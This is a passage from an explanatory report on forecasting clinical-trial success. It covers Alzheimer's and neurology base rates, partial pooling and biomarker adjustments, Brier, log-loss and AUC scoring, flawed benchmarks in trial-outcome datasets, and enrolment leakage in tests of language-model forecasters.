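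The 0.4% figure is cited more widely than the 8%, and not always accurately. Guth describes it as the success rate of disease-modifying compounds in Phase II and Phase III, but the 244 compounds also include symptomatic drugs and compounds in Phase I. The single success was a symptomatic drug, so the study found no successes among disease-modifying treatments.

### What has changed since 2012

Two later counts cover longer periods. *New Report Details the Setbacks and Challenges to Alzheimer's Research* (2018), from PhRMA, the trade association for large drug companies, lists 146 unsuccessful medicines and 4 approvals between 1998 and 2017, an approval rate of 2.7%. *Alzheimer's Disease*, a review of two decades of failed trials, lists 98 failed compounds and 2 successes in Phases II and III since 2003, a success rate of 2.0%.

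Both counts estimate the chance of approval, not the chance of moving from Phase II to Phase III. On this measure, Alzheimer's disease is far below the rest of neurology. A neurology programme in Phase II has a 12.3% chance of approval by BIO's 2021 rates. The Alzheimer's rate is 2.0% in a sample of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, but not 12%. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, compares the 2.0% with an average of 17.8% across therapeutic areas, and adds that Alzheimer's drugs take longer to develop (7.6 years against 5.5).

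The two successes are weaker than the word suggests. FDA approved aducanumab on the evidence of its effect on amyloid, and Biogen withdrew it from the market in 2024. Oligomannate was approved in China. Since that count, FDA has approved two amyloid antibodies that slow decline in patients with early disease, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. Adding them gives 4 successes out of 102, or 3.9%, but the current figure is probably lower because this leaves out the drugs that have failed since the count.

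The approvals also affect how the older rates should be read. In 2012, no one had shown that removing amyloid helps patients. Trials of two drugs have since shown a modest benefit, so a new amyloid antibody starts with a better-supported target, but it can still fail. Walters (2026) reported in October, in *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial*, that Acumen Pharmaceuticals' sabirnetug lowered amyloid in its Phase II trial but missed its main goal on cognition. Acumen plans to stop developing it, so it will count as a suspension.

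Diranersen, a Biogen drug that reduces production of a different protein, tau, will probably count as an advance, because the company plans to start Phase III in 2027 despite mixed Phase II results (pharmaphorum, *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD*, 2026). Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that after 96 weeks in Phase II, patients on the 60 mg dose had declined 38% less than those who began on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on an 18-point scale. An earlier analysis at 76 weeks had disappointed investors, partly because higher doses worked less well, the reverse of what one expects from an effective drug.

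AR1001, a daily pill from the Korean company AriBio, is harder to classify. In a Phase III trial of 1,535 patients, its overall effect was not statistically significant. Among patients who took no other Alzheimer's drug, it slowed decline by 31% over a year. AriBio will ask the FDA whether there is a path to approval. Until the company files for approval or gives up, the programme counts as unfinished, even though the trial failed by the usual standard.

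Today's Alzheimer's drugs are also different from those of 2002 to 2012. Back then, about half the compounds meant to slow the disease targeted amyloid. In 2026, amyloid drugs make up 18% of the pipeline, according to UNLV's *Alzheimer's drug development pipeline shows impressive growth*, a summary of Cummings's latest annual report. Another 35% are drugs already approved for other conditions. The pipeline has grown too. ADDF's *Goodes Prize Recipient Dr. Jeff Cummings' 2026 Alzheimer's Drug Pipeline Report* (2026) puts it at 158 therapies, up from 93 ten years earlier. (ADDF is the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation, a charity that funds such research.)

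So the old Alzheimer's class matches the imagined tablet by disease but not by type of drug, and possibly not by the standard of evidence sponsors now want before funding Phase III. A new count would help and wouldn't take long to build. According to the UNLV summary, 29 Phase II trials are expected to produce results in 2026 alone. Three years at that pace would give nearly 90 outcomes, about half as many as in the 2014 study but much better documented.

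### Close matches and large samples

The usual way to express how much luck there is in a rate is a 95% interval. If p is the observed rate and n the number of transitions, the simplest version is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In Phase II, neurology had 135 advances out of 504, a rate of 26.8% with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 30.7%. Urology had 6 out of 40, a rate of 15.0% with an interval of 3.9% to 26.1%. These intervals use the normal approximation, which works badly when there are only a few advances. The Wilson interval is better, and gives 7.1% to 29.1% for urology and 23.1% to 30.8% for neurology, almost the same as before.

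The all-medicine rate of 28.9% lies inside the Wilson intervals for both neurology and urology. So BIO's Phase II data do not show that neurology is worse than average. Even urology, which had half the average rate over the decade, could just about have an average underlying rate and have done worse by chance.

These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat each programme as an independent test. Programmes aimed at the same target tend to fail together, as the amyloid drugs did. If k programmes share each target and their outcomes have correlation r, a class of n programmes carries as much information as n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With five programmes per target and a correlation of 0.2, neurology's 504 programmes are equivalent to 280 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 22% to 32%.

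A narrow class is a closer match, but chance affects its rate more. As a rule of thumb, it is better to use the narrow class alone only if you think its true rate differs from the broad one by more than the narrow rate's standard error, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). At rates near 27%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for 175 programmes, 7 for 40 and 12 for 14.

Pfizer's own records are an example of a reference class that matches closely but has a tiny sample. Zhu describes an analysis of 44 of the company's Phase II programmes, of which 10 advanced. The analysts asked whether the company had shown that enough drug reached its target in the body, that the drug bound to the target, and that it then had a biological effect. Of the 14 programmes with good evidence on all three counts, 8 advanced, compared with none of the 12 where the evidence was missing or partial.

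The contrast is large enough to be more than luck, but the rates are imprecise. The interval for 8 out of 14 runs from 33% to 79%, and the interval for 0 out of 12 reaches 24%. Pfizer also selected the drugs and made the decisions about them itself, and people who know that a programme succeeded may judge its early evidence more favourably. A forecaster with this kind of information should raise or lower the estimate, but 57% and 0% are too extreme to use directly.

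Rare diseases of the central nervous system are another small class. Wong and colleagues report a 5.0% likelihood of approval for them. Without the unfinished programmes, which their main table also removes, about 8 of 91 were approved, or 8.8%, with an interval of 4.5% to 16.4%. The 15.0% likelihood for all central nervous system drugs in their data is still inside that interval.

### Combining the two

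A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the narrow class and the broad one. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two, and the narrow class gets more weight the larger it is:

pooled rate = (s + m × p₀) ÷ (n + m)

Here s is the number of advances in the narrow class, n is its number of transitions, and p₀ is the broad rate. m sets how strongly the formula pulls the narrow rate towards the broad one, as if we had added m imaginary programmes that advanced at the broad rate. If n equals m, the result is halfway between the two rates.

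The value of m depends on how much the true rates vary between areas. If all areas had the same true rate, every difference between them would be luck and m should be huge. If they vary widely, m should be small, because the average then says little about any one area. In the standard model, which assumes that the areas' true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

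m = p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ V − 1

V is the variance of the true rates, which we can estimate as the variance of the observed rates minus the variance due to chance. The Phase II rates of the fourteen named areas in BIO's 2006–2015 table average 35.2%, with a variance of 0.0091. Given the number of transitions in each area, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0020. V is therefore about 0.0071, so true rates typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points. Then m = 0.352 × 0.648 ÷ 0.0071 − 1, or about 31.

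With m = 31 and the 2021 all-medicine rate of 28.9%, urology's rate rises from 15.0% to (6 + 31 × 0.289) ÷ (40 + 31), or 21.1%. Pooling barely changes neurology's rate, from 26.8% to 26.9%, because its sample is so large.

The estimate of m is rough because it comes from only fourteen areas, and the rate for one of them, hematology, is far above the rest. Leaving out hematology raises m to about 57, but urology's pooled rate then rises only to 23.2%, so the exact value of m matters little. The choice of p₀ can matter as much. The all-medicine rate counts every programme equally, so it leans towards cancer, which has the most programmes and a low rate. In 2006–2015, the simple average of the areas was 35.2%, compared with 30.7% for all programmes together.

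Pooling also can't predict changes in a rate. Urology's 2006–2015 rate of 32.7% was close to the average, so pooling would have barely changed it and would have missed the fall to 15.0%.

For the Alzheimer's tablet, the natural broad class is neurology, so p₀ is 26.8%. If diseases within neurology vary about as much as areas do (we can't check this from BIO's area table), m is again about 31. The published 8% then becomes 10.8%, and the 25% obtained by filling in missing passes becomes 25.3%. The two rates are still far apart after pooling, because pooling corrects for chance and the rates differ in how the programmes were counted.

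A reasonable starting forecast for this tablet is therefore about a 20% chance of reaching Phase III and about a 2% to 4% chance of approval. The 20% is a judgement, set below neurology's rate because both defensible corrections to the Alzheimer's count leave the Alzheimer's rate lower, and well above the 8% that a quick search turns up. These forecasts imply that 10% to 20% of Alzheimer's drugs that reach Phase III win approval, against 46% for neurology as a whole. This is consistent with Esham's account of drugs that advance on biomarker evidence and then fail.

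The choice of class also affects forecasts for other brain diseases. Suppose 100 of neurology's 504 Phase II programmes were for Alzheimer's disease and 11 of them advanced. Then 124 of the other 404 advanced, or 31%. A forecaster who uses the neurology row for an epilepsy drug may start slightly too low.

### Adjusting for biomarkers

A programme's chances might also depend on features other than its disease, such as whether the sponsor uses a selection biomarker, a test that picks patients likely to respond. BIO's 2021 report gives a Phase II rate of 46.3% for programmes that use one and 28.3% for those that don't. The previous edition, covering 2006–2015, put the likelihood of approval from Phase I at 25.9% with a selection biomarker and 8.4% without one, a ratio of about three. In the 2021 edition, that ratio is about two.

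The Alzheimer's trial might well use such a test, for example a brain scan that confirms amyloid. It would still be a mistake to scale neurology's 26.8% up to about 44% using the ratio of 46.3 to 28.3, because that ratio comes almost entirely from cancer.

Wong and colleagues compare programmes with and without selection biomarkers. Of the 840 Phase II transitions with a biomarker, 742 were in cancer, where the Phase II rate was 38.8% with a biomarker and 17.4% without. In the central nervous system group, the rate was 28.6% with a biomarker (12 of 42) and 30.2% without. Outside cancer, 36 of 98 biomarker programmes advanced. About 31 would have advanced at the rates for programmes without a biomarker in the same areas, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

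The evidence therefore doesn't support any upward adjustment for a brain disease, though 42 programmes are too few to exclude a moderate benefit. Wong and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the figures outside cancer. Doctors can use a mutation that drives a tumour to identify the patients a drug should help. A scan that shows amyloid confirms Alzheimer's disease but doesn't show which patients will respond.

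Another reason not to adjust the forecast is that the class's rate may already include the benefit of testing patients for amyloid. FDA approved lecanemab and donanemab only for patients with confirmed amyloid, and sponsors of newer drugs for early disease commonly select patients in the same way. If most programmes in a class already use the test, adjusting for it would count its benefit twice.

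It also matters which kind of biomarker a source means. When Wong and colleagues widened their definition to include trials that were evaluating new biomarkers as signs of benefit or harm, the advantage in overall success disappeared. Esham's criticism of neurology was about biomarkers used as evidence that a drug works, rather than to pick patients.

### Adjusting for genetics

Another feature is human genetic support, meaning that people with natural variants of the gene for the drug's target have a higher or lower risk of the disease. This suggests that a drug that acts on the target would also affect the disease. The best-known estimate, from Minikel, Painter and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), is that drugs with such support are 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to launch as drugs without it. The ratio varied between therapeutic areas and phases.

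The factor of 2.6 covers the whole path to market, so applying it to a single phase would be wrong. Multiplying neurology's Phase II rate by 2.6 gives 70%, far above the Phase II rate in any area of medicine.

Alzheimer's disease shows that even the right version of the ratio can mislead. Amyloid has some of the strongest genetic support of any target in neurology, because mutations in the gene for the protein it comes from cause an inherited, early form of the disease. A forecaster in 2005 who raised the odds for drugs with genetic support would have raised them for amyloid drugs, which then failed for most of two decades. The genetic evidence did point to a real cause, but sponsors could not learn from it when in the disease to treat or how much amyloid a drug had to remove.

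### Why the factors don't multiply

Multiplying neurology's 26.8% base rate by a separate factor for each favourable feature, such as a biomarker or genetics, can give a probability above 100%. Three features, each with the biomarker ratio of 1.64, would do so. Using odds (the chance of advancing divided by the chance of stopping) avoids this problem but can still count the same evidence twice.

In this invented set of 1,000 Phase II programmes, the two features often occur together, as they do in cancers with a known mutation.

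| Programmes | Number | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Selection biomarker only | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Genetic support only | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Of the 150 programmes with a biomarker, 65 advanced (43%), compared with 215 of the 850 without one (25%), a ratio of 1.7. The ratio for genetic support is the same. Multiplying the 25% rate for programmes with neither feature by 1.7 twice gives 73% for programmes with both, but only 50% of those advanced. Each ratio already includes much of the other feature's effect, because most programmes with one feature have both.

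The best remedy is to use a class of programmes that share all the relevant features, if it is large enough. Otherwise, a forecaster can fit a statistical model to all the features together, as some of the forecasting models discussed later do. If neither is possible, the cautious choice is to adjust only for the feature with the best evidence in the same area of medicine. A forecaster following this approach would make no adjustment for the Alzheimer's tablet.

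### A matched class: programmes that used AI

When the question is whether a particular feature helps, the best reference class is programmes that lack the feature but are otherwise similar. IQVIA attempted this in its 2026 comparison, the source of the 75% Phase I rate that Roland reports for small companies' AI-enabled programmes.

An unmatched comparison shows why matching matters. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes an analysis by PitchBook, a financial data company, that compared biotechs built around AI with the whole industry. The AI biotechs had success rates of 80% to 90% in Phase I (industry average 40% to 65%) and 40% in Phase II (industry average 29%). IQVIA's matched comparison found no advantage in Phase II. PitchBook's companies had completed only 10 trials. Even if all 10 had been in Phase II, the confidence interval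 around 40% would run from 17% to 69%, so the apparent Phase II advantage has almost no support.

IQVIA matched the type and size of company, which removes the differences that licensing and selection create between small and large companies. Roland does not say that IQVIA matched the disease, the kind of molecule or the target. This could matter a lot, because most of the AI programmes used the software to design a molecule, usually for a known target. If the comparison programmes more often aimed at newer targets, the AI group would have had an advantage regardless of who designed its molecules.

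Roland also does not report the number of programmes, so the precision of the 75% is unknown. The interval would be 53% to 89% if 15 of 20 programmes advanced, and 66% to 82% if 75 of 100 did. The IQVIA Institute's summary of the full report lists "increased success rates among AI-driven programs" as a key finding but omits that the increase occurred only in Phase I.

Even if the Alzheimer's company had designed its tablet with AI, the Phase II forecast should stay at about 20%, because Roland gives no separate figures for brain diseases, where the hardest problem has usually been choosing what to target.

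## Scoring a model against the base rate

The outcome for the Alzheimer's tablet can't prove the 20% forecast right or wrong, because the drug will either advance or stop. But a few standard formulas can score a forecaster's record over a hundred such forecasts. Testers often go wrong when they compare that score with the score the base rate would get, because they take the base rate from a different kind of case or a different definition of success.

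### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (f − o)²

The Brier score is the mean of (f − o)² over N programmes, where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the programme advanced and 0 if it stopped. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the programme advances and 0.36 if it stops, and forecasting 50% for every programme always scores 0.25.

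The imaginary model from the first section gave 30 Phase II programmes a 60% chance of advancing and 70 others a 15% chance. Eighteen of the first group and 11 of the second advanced.

| Forecast | Advanced | Stopped | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 × 0.16 | 12 × 0.36 | 7.2 |
| 15% | 11 × 0.7225 | 59 × 0.0225 | 9.3 |

The total is 16.5, so the model's Brier score is 0.165. Saying 29% for all 100 programmes would have scored 0.206. The Brier skill score compares the two:

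Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

This gives a skill of 1 − 0.165 ÷ 0.206, or 20%. A skill of zero means the model did no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it did worse. With only 100 programmes, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 38%.

The score of a constant forecast has a simple form. If a share p of the programmes advances and the forecaster says c every time, then

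Brier score = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

If a forecaster gives every trial the same probability, the best choice is the base rate p, which has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). For neurology, using BIO's 2021 rates, that score is 0.249 in Phase I, 0.196 in Phase II, 0.249 in Phase III and 0.115 at filing. A model with a Brier score of 0.15 would therefore be better than the base rate in Phase II but worse at filing.

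The term (c − p)² is the amount a wrong base rate adds to the reference forecast's score. Using the all-medicine rate of 28.9% for neurology instead of 26.8% adds only 0.0004, but a large error adds much more. Suppose a tester uses Wong and colleagues' path-by-path rate for the central nervous system, 51.9%, as the reference forecast, and 26.8% of the test programmes advance. The reference scores 0.196 + 0.063 = 0.259. A forecaster who knows nothing about any drug and always predicts 26.8% scores 0.196, and so appears to have 24% skill. That is more than the imaginary model achieved by telling programmes apart.

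### Log loss and calibration

Log loss is the other common score for probabilities:

log loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ [o × ln f + (1 − o) × ln(1 − f)]

Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a programme advances after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 4.6. For a forecast of 0%, the log loss would be infinite. Forecasting 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.693, and the best constant forecast for neurology in Phase II gives 0.581.

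Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match observed frequencies. To check it, the tester groups programmes with similar forecasts and compares each group's forecast with the share that advanced. The imaginary model is well calibrated because 60% of the programmes in its 60% group advanced, as did 15.7% of those in its 15% group.

Good calibration alone is not skill, since a constant forecast at the right rate is perfectly calibrated too. The forecasts also have to differ in a way that tracks the outcomes, which statisticians call resolution. If each group has n programmes with the same forecast f, and a share s of them advanced, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

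Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration error − resolution

calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N)(f − s)²

resolution = Σ (n ÷ N)(s − p)²

For the imaginary model, the calibration error is almost zero and the resolution is 0.041, which accounts for the whole drop from 0.206 to 0.165. A model beats the correct base rate only if its resolution is larger than its calibration error.

### Three meanings of success

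A sponsor can complete a trial that misses its endpoint, and can drop a drug whose trial succeeded. Acumen's Alzheimer's drug sabirnetug counts as a success if the label (the outcome a model has to predict) is completing Phase II, but as a failure if the label is meeting the endpoint or advancing. Completion and advancement also have very different base rates. Wong and colleagues found that sponsors completed 81.1% of Phase II trials, whereas 28.9% of Phase II programmes in BIO's 2021 report advanced.

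If someone tests a model on whether trials finish but uses the 28.9% transition rate as the reference forecast, the reference gets a Brier score of 0.426. A model that forecasts 81.1% for every trial scores 0.153, an apparent skill of 64%, even though it has learned only that most trials finish.

Endpoint results fall in between. For several years, TOP (Trial Outcome Prediction) was the only public set of hand-labelled trial outcomes, though its first version did not use hand labels. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced that version in *HINT*, a paper named after its forecasting model. They took 7,062 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov and called a trial a success if the p-value for its main result was below 0.05. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the drug had no effect. It does not show the direction of the effect, so a drug that did significantly worse than placebo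 could count as a success. Under this rule, 48.8% of the trials were successes.

In the journal version of the paper, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the rule with labels from a team at IQVIA and enlarged the set to 17,538 trials. They defined success as meeting the primary endpoint, and the share of successes rose to 57.0%. They trained on trials that had ended before 2014 and tested on trials that started later, which left 12,465 trials. The table compares the success shares in that set with BIO's transition rates.

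| Phase | BIO 2021, programmes that advanced | TOP, all trials | TOP, training and validation | TOP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 56.3% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 49.8% | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 67.8% | 65.5% | 74.9% |

Forecasting BIO's base rate of 28.9% for every Phase II trial in TOP gives a Brier score of 0.294, which is worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% every time. The gap is wider on the test trials alone, where 28.9% scores 0.318 and 47.7%, the success rate in the earlier trials, scores 0.253. A forecaster who gave every test trial a 47.7% chance would therefore seem to have 20% skill over BIO's base rate.

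The label explains only part of the difference, because the trials in TOP are also a selected sample. Fu and colleagues kept small-molecule drugs whose chemical structure they could find in DrugBank, a public database. Companies often keep the structures of experimental drugs secret, so this rule probably favours drugs that got further. TOP also counts trials instead of programmes, so a drug with four Phase II trials counts four times.

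The mix of years and diseases also affects the base rate. Among trials that began before 2000, 24% succeeded, compared with 61% of those that began between 2010 and 2014. Trials for nervous system diseases succeeded 59% of the time across all phases, slightly above TOP's overall 57%, although neurology is below average at every stage in BIO's data. A forecaster who lowered the odds for neurology drugs based on BIO's data would score worse on TOP.

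Later papers have made the definition less clear. *PyTrial* (Wang, Theodorou and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software package for testing such models, describes TOP's label in one place as meeting the primary endpoint and in another as approval for sale. *TrialBench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has a "trial approval" label, taken from the commercial database Trialtrove, that means passing a phase. For the related task of predicting why trials fail, it leaves out trials that stopped for business reasons because these are hard to predict. That is reasonable for this purpose, but removing one kind of failure raises the share of successes.

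### How the CTO dataset makes its labels

Hand labelling is slow, and TOP covers few recent trials. Gao, Pradeepkumar and colleagues built a much larger set, CTO (Clinical Trial Outcome), with labels for about 125,000 drug and biologic trials (*Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes*, 2024). They define success as meeting the primary endpoints and being able to progress, which for Phase III can mean regulatory approval.

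In practice a program applies a few rules first. A trial that the sponsor terminated, withdrew or suspended is a failure. A completed trial is a success if any p-value for a primary endpoint is below 0.05, whether or not the drug went on to the next phase. For the rest, the program gathers hints:

- a language model's reading of published abstracts
- links to later trials and FDA approvals
- the tone of news headlines
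- the sponsor's share price in the week after completion
- counts of patients, dropouts, sites, amendments and side effects

A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, then combines the hints into a probability of success. Gao and colleagues trained it on TOP's labels, so for these trials CTO largely uses TOP's definition of success, which is that the trial met its endpoint.

The rules lead to some debatable classifications. Gao and colleagues found about 1,200 terminated trials that had reported at least one significant primary result, including one that stopped because it could not enrol enough patients.

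The labels agree with TOP's test set with a reported F1 score of 0.909. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted successes that were real) and recall (the share of real successes that the model found). When successes are common, even a method with no skill can have a high F1. Calling every trial a success gives an F1 of 0.77 on the same test set, where 62% of trials succeeded, and 0.86 in Phase III alone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.729, which is good but less impressive.

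Gao and colleagues also compared CTO with about 11,000 recent trials that they labelled separately, and got an F1 of 97.1 out of 100. But the same rules on termination and p-values determined the labels for most of those trials in both sets. On the harder cases, where experts had to read the publications and news, the F1 was 72.7. No published transition rate matches a label made this way, so the base rate for testing a model on CTO has to come from CTO itself.

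### A 40% gain over an "industry benchmark"

In a doctoral thesis posted in December 2025, *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, Doane, who works at Biogen, set out to forecast the success of neuroscience trials from their public descriptions alone. The thesis compares these forecasts with the kind of published success rate that drug companies use.

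Doane collected 101,145 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, used CTO's labels as the outcomes, and picked out 32,106 neuroscience trials by searching for a long list of disease names. The final forecaster used BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical text. For each phase, Doane trained one model on trials that ended before 2019, covering all diseases, then tested it on neuroscience trials that ended in 2019 or later. The mean Brier score over the three phases was 0.185.

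The thesis uses two benchmarks, each a constant forecast for every trial in a phase. The industry benchmark is Citeline's success rate for 2015–2024, with neurology weighted at 76% and psychiatry at 24%. The dataset benchmark is the average success probability that CTO assigns to the test trials. The last column gives the best possible constant forecast, which is worked out below and is not in the thesis.

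| Phase | Model | Industry benchmark | Dataset benchmark | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 0.163 | 0.261 (says 48.2%) | 0.187 (says 63.2%) | 0.16 (says 80%) |
| Phase II | 0.238 | 0.408 (says 29.0%) | 0.218 (says 56.7%) | 0.18 (says 77%) |
| Phase III | 0.155 | 0.247 (says 50.5%) | 0.170 (says 65.4%) | 0.14 (says 84%) |
| Mean | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.192 | 0.157 |

The model's mean Brier score is about 40% lower than the industry benchmark's, the result given in the thesis's abstract, but only 4% lower than the dataset benchmark's. The improvement over the dataset benchmark is 13% in Phase I and 9% in Phase III, but in Phase II the model is 9% worse. Doane writes that the model beat the dataset benchmark on both Brier score and log loss in all three phases, but the thesis's own table shows that the model's log loss is higher, and therefore worse, in every phase. In Phase II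 it is 0.956, while predicting 50% for every trial would have scored 0.693, so the model must have been confidently wrong quite often.

Even the 4% is too generous, because the dataset benchmark is not the share of successes in the data that Doane scored. The formula for a constant forecast, rearranged, gives that share:

p = (Brier score − c²) ÷ (1 − 2c)

In Phase II, the industry benchmark's Brier score implies that (0.408 − 0.084) ÷ 0.42, or 77%, of the trials were labeled successes, far above the 56.7% in the dataset benchmark. The log losses and the model's precision and recall also give 77%. The same check gives about 80% in Phase I and 84% in Phase III. Doane probably averaged CTO's probabilities to get the dataset benchmark, but scored the forecasts against labels rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding counts a trial with a 60% chance of having succeeded as a success.

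A constant forecast at those shares has a mean Brier score of 0.157, and the model did worse in all three phases, though only slightly in Phase I. Doane rightly points out that a benchmark built from test outcomes puts the model at a disadvantage, since nobody could have known the exact shares beforehand. A fair benchmark would use the success share among the pre-2019 training trials, rounded in the same way, which the thesis does not report. But that benchmark would have to miss the true shares by about 17 percentage points to score as badly as the model.

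Most of the model's 40% gain over the industry benchmark comes from the choice of benchmark. Doane used Citeline's 29.0%, the share of Phase II programmes that advance, as the benchmark for a set of trials, 77% of which CTO counts as successes. Forecasting 77% for every trial would have beaten that benchmark by 48%, more than the model did.

Doane also reports that the model's forecast was closer to the outcome than the industry benchmark in 70% of trials. This measure has the same fault. If 77% of trials succeed, a constant forecast of 30% is closer to the outcome than a constant forecast of 29% in 77% of trials. Similarly, a constant forecast slightly above the benchmark would be closer than the benchmark in about 80% of Phase I trials and 84% of Phase III trials. The model was closer in 76%, 71% and 64% of trials in Phases I, II and III, respectively.

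### What AUC hides

Doane's model did learn something. Its mean AUC is 0.74, well above the 0.5 of random guessing. (The next section takes up whether some of that came from leakage, meaning information about the outcome in the registry text.) AUC is the probability that a forecaster ranks a random success above a random failure:

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one success and one failure

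The imaginary model's forecasts covered 29 successes and 71 failures, which make 2,059 pairs of one success and one failure. The model ranked 1,062 of these pairs correctly, since it put 18 successes in its 60% group and 59 failures in its 15% group. It tied on another 865, which each count as half. Its AUC is 1,494.5 ÷ 2,059, or 0.73.

Only the order of the forecasts enters this calculation. Suppose the same model had said 90% instead of 60%, and 50% instead of 15%.

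| Forecasts | Brier score | Skill against 29% | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% for all 100 | 0.206 | 0% | 0.602 | 0.50 |
| 60% for 30, 15% for 70 | 0.165 | 20% | 0.506 | 0.73 |
| 90% for 30, 50% for 70 | 0.274 | −33% | 0.780 | 0.73 |

The last two forecasters have the same AUC, but one is much better than the base rate and the other much worse. Any constant forecast has an AUC of 0.5, however wrong it is, so AUC can't show whether a model's probabilities are better than the base rate. If a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are poor, the tester can often fix them by rescaling the forecasts using a separate set of past cases, but the rescaled model then needs a new test.

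A model can also raise its AUC by reproducing the table of base rates. In a test with 100 Phase II programmes and 100 filings, a forecaster who gives each one BIO's 2021 rate for its stage (28.9% for Phase II, 90.6% for filings) gets an AUC of 0.82 without distinguishing between programmes in the same stage. The problem is milder in a test within one phase. If a forecaster gives each Phase II programme in BIO's 2006–2015 data the rate for its therapeutic area, the AUC is about 0.60 and the Brier skill against the all-area rate is only 3%. A model that reaches 0.60 in Phase II across all of medicine may have learned little more than that hematology drugs succeed more often than cancer drugs.

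Two other common measures, the area under the precision–recall curve and F1, also depend on the success share. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for predicting success changes, and a forecaster who guesses at random gets an area about equal to the success share. An area of 0.56 on TOP's Phase II test trials is therefore about what random guessing would get. Predicting success every time gives F1 scores of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.86 for the three phases, all higher than the 0.665, 0.620 and 0.847 that Fu and colleagues reported for their own model in 2022.

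PyTrial encourages these choices. For yes-or-no outcomes such as trial success, it calculates accuracy, AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve. It offers mean squared error only for numerical outcomes, although applying it to predicted probabilities of success would give the Brier score. The standard settings therefore don't show researchers whether the probabilities are accurate.

An investor deciding which ten of fifty Phase II programmes to study first needs only a good ranking within that phase, but valuing the programmes requires accurate probabilities. The drug from the first section would be worth $524 million on entering Phase III. If its true chance of getting there from Phase II is 60%, it is worth $314 million today. An investor who believes the forecaster who says 90% would pay $472 million.

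## Checking that the test was fair

A model can beat the right base rate on past trials and still be unable to forecast, because it may have had information about the results. Someone may have filled in one of its inputs after the trial ended, or its training text may have included news of the result. Both kinds of leakage improve a model's Brier score or AUC without improving its ability to forecast.

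*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) measured how much each kind helps four language models forecast cancer trials. Neurology forecasts probably have the same problems, because ClinicalTrials.gov uses the same record format for every disease.

### The trials, the label and the base rate

In October 2026 Fezzi downloaded the Phase III cancer trials with posted results and kept 2,366 that had completed or stopped. The models forecast the 675 that started after 2015.

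The label is whether the trial completed. The registry defines a completed trial as one that "concluded normally" and a terminated trial as one that stopped early and will not restart. Neither status shows whether the drug worked. Among the 434 stopped trials, sponsors cited recruitment problems in 28.1% of cases, business or funding reasons in 16.6%, lack of efficacy in 15.7%, safety in 8.3%, and another reason or none in the rest.

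The base-rate forecast gives every trial an 84.2% chance of completion, the rate among the 1,691 trials that started by 2015. This is the right kind of reference because it uses earlier data from the same registry, with the same label. Only 75.4% of the newer trials completed, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.193, slightly worse than the 0.185 of the best possible constant forecast.

Part of the fall from 84.2% to 75.4% may come from how trials were selected. A trial that began in 2021 is in the sample only if it had ended and posted results by October 2026, which favours trials that stopped early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem called logical leakage, in which the date of the test rules out some answers. For example, if a trial due to end in 2030 appears in a 2026 set of finished trials, it must have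 stopped early. Fezzi's prompts left out the dates, so the models could not infer answers this way.

Each prompt described the trial's design, including the disease, treatments, main endpoints, number of patients and eligibility rules, but left out its title and registry number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash each estimated the trial's chance of completion on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, Fezzi trained a gradient-boosted tree on the older trials. This is an ordinary statistical model that adds up many small decision trees.

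Fezzi used Claude, which belongs to one of the model families under test, to write analysis code and draft the text. Fezzi is releasing every prompt and reply, so others can recheck the numbers.

### An input that changes after the outcome

The number of patients in a trial's registry record can differ from the number planned. The registry has a single enrolment field, which holds either the target or the actual number, according to its *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*. Sponsors must enter the actual number when they mark the trial's primary completion date as "actual", as Florida State University's *Clinical Trial Registration Data Elements* explains. If a sponsor plans a trial of 400 patients and stops it after 150, the record then shows 150.

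Fezzi recovered the planned enrollment numbers from the registry's archive of old versions. The median completed trial enrolled 102% of its target, and the median stopped trial enrolled 47%.

| What ranks the trials | AUC |
|---|---|
| Planned enrolment | 0.455 |
| Actual enrolment | 0.659 |
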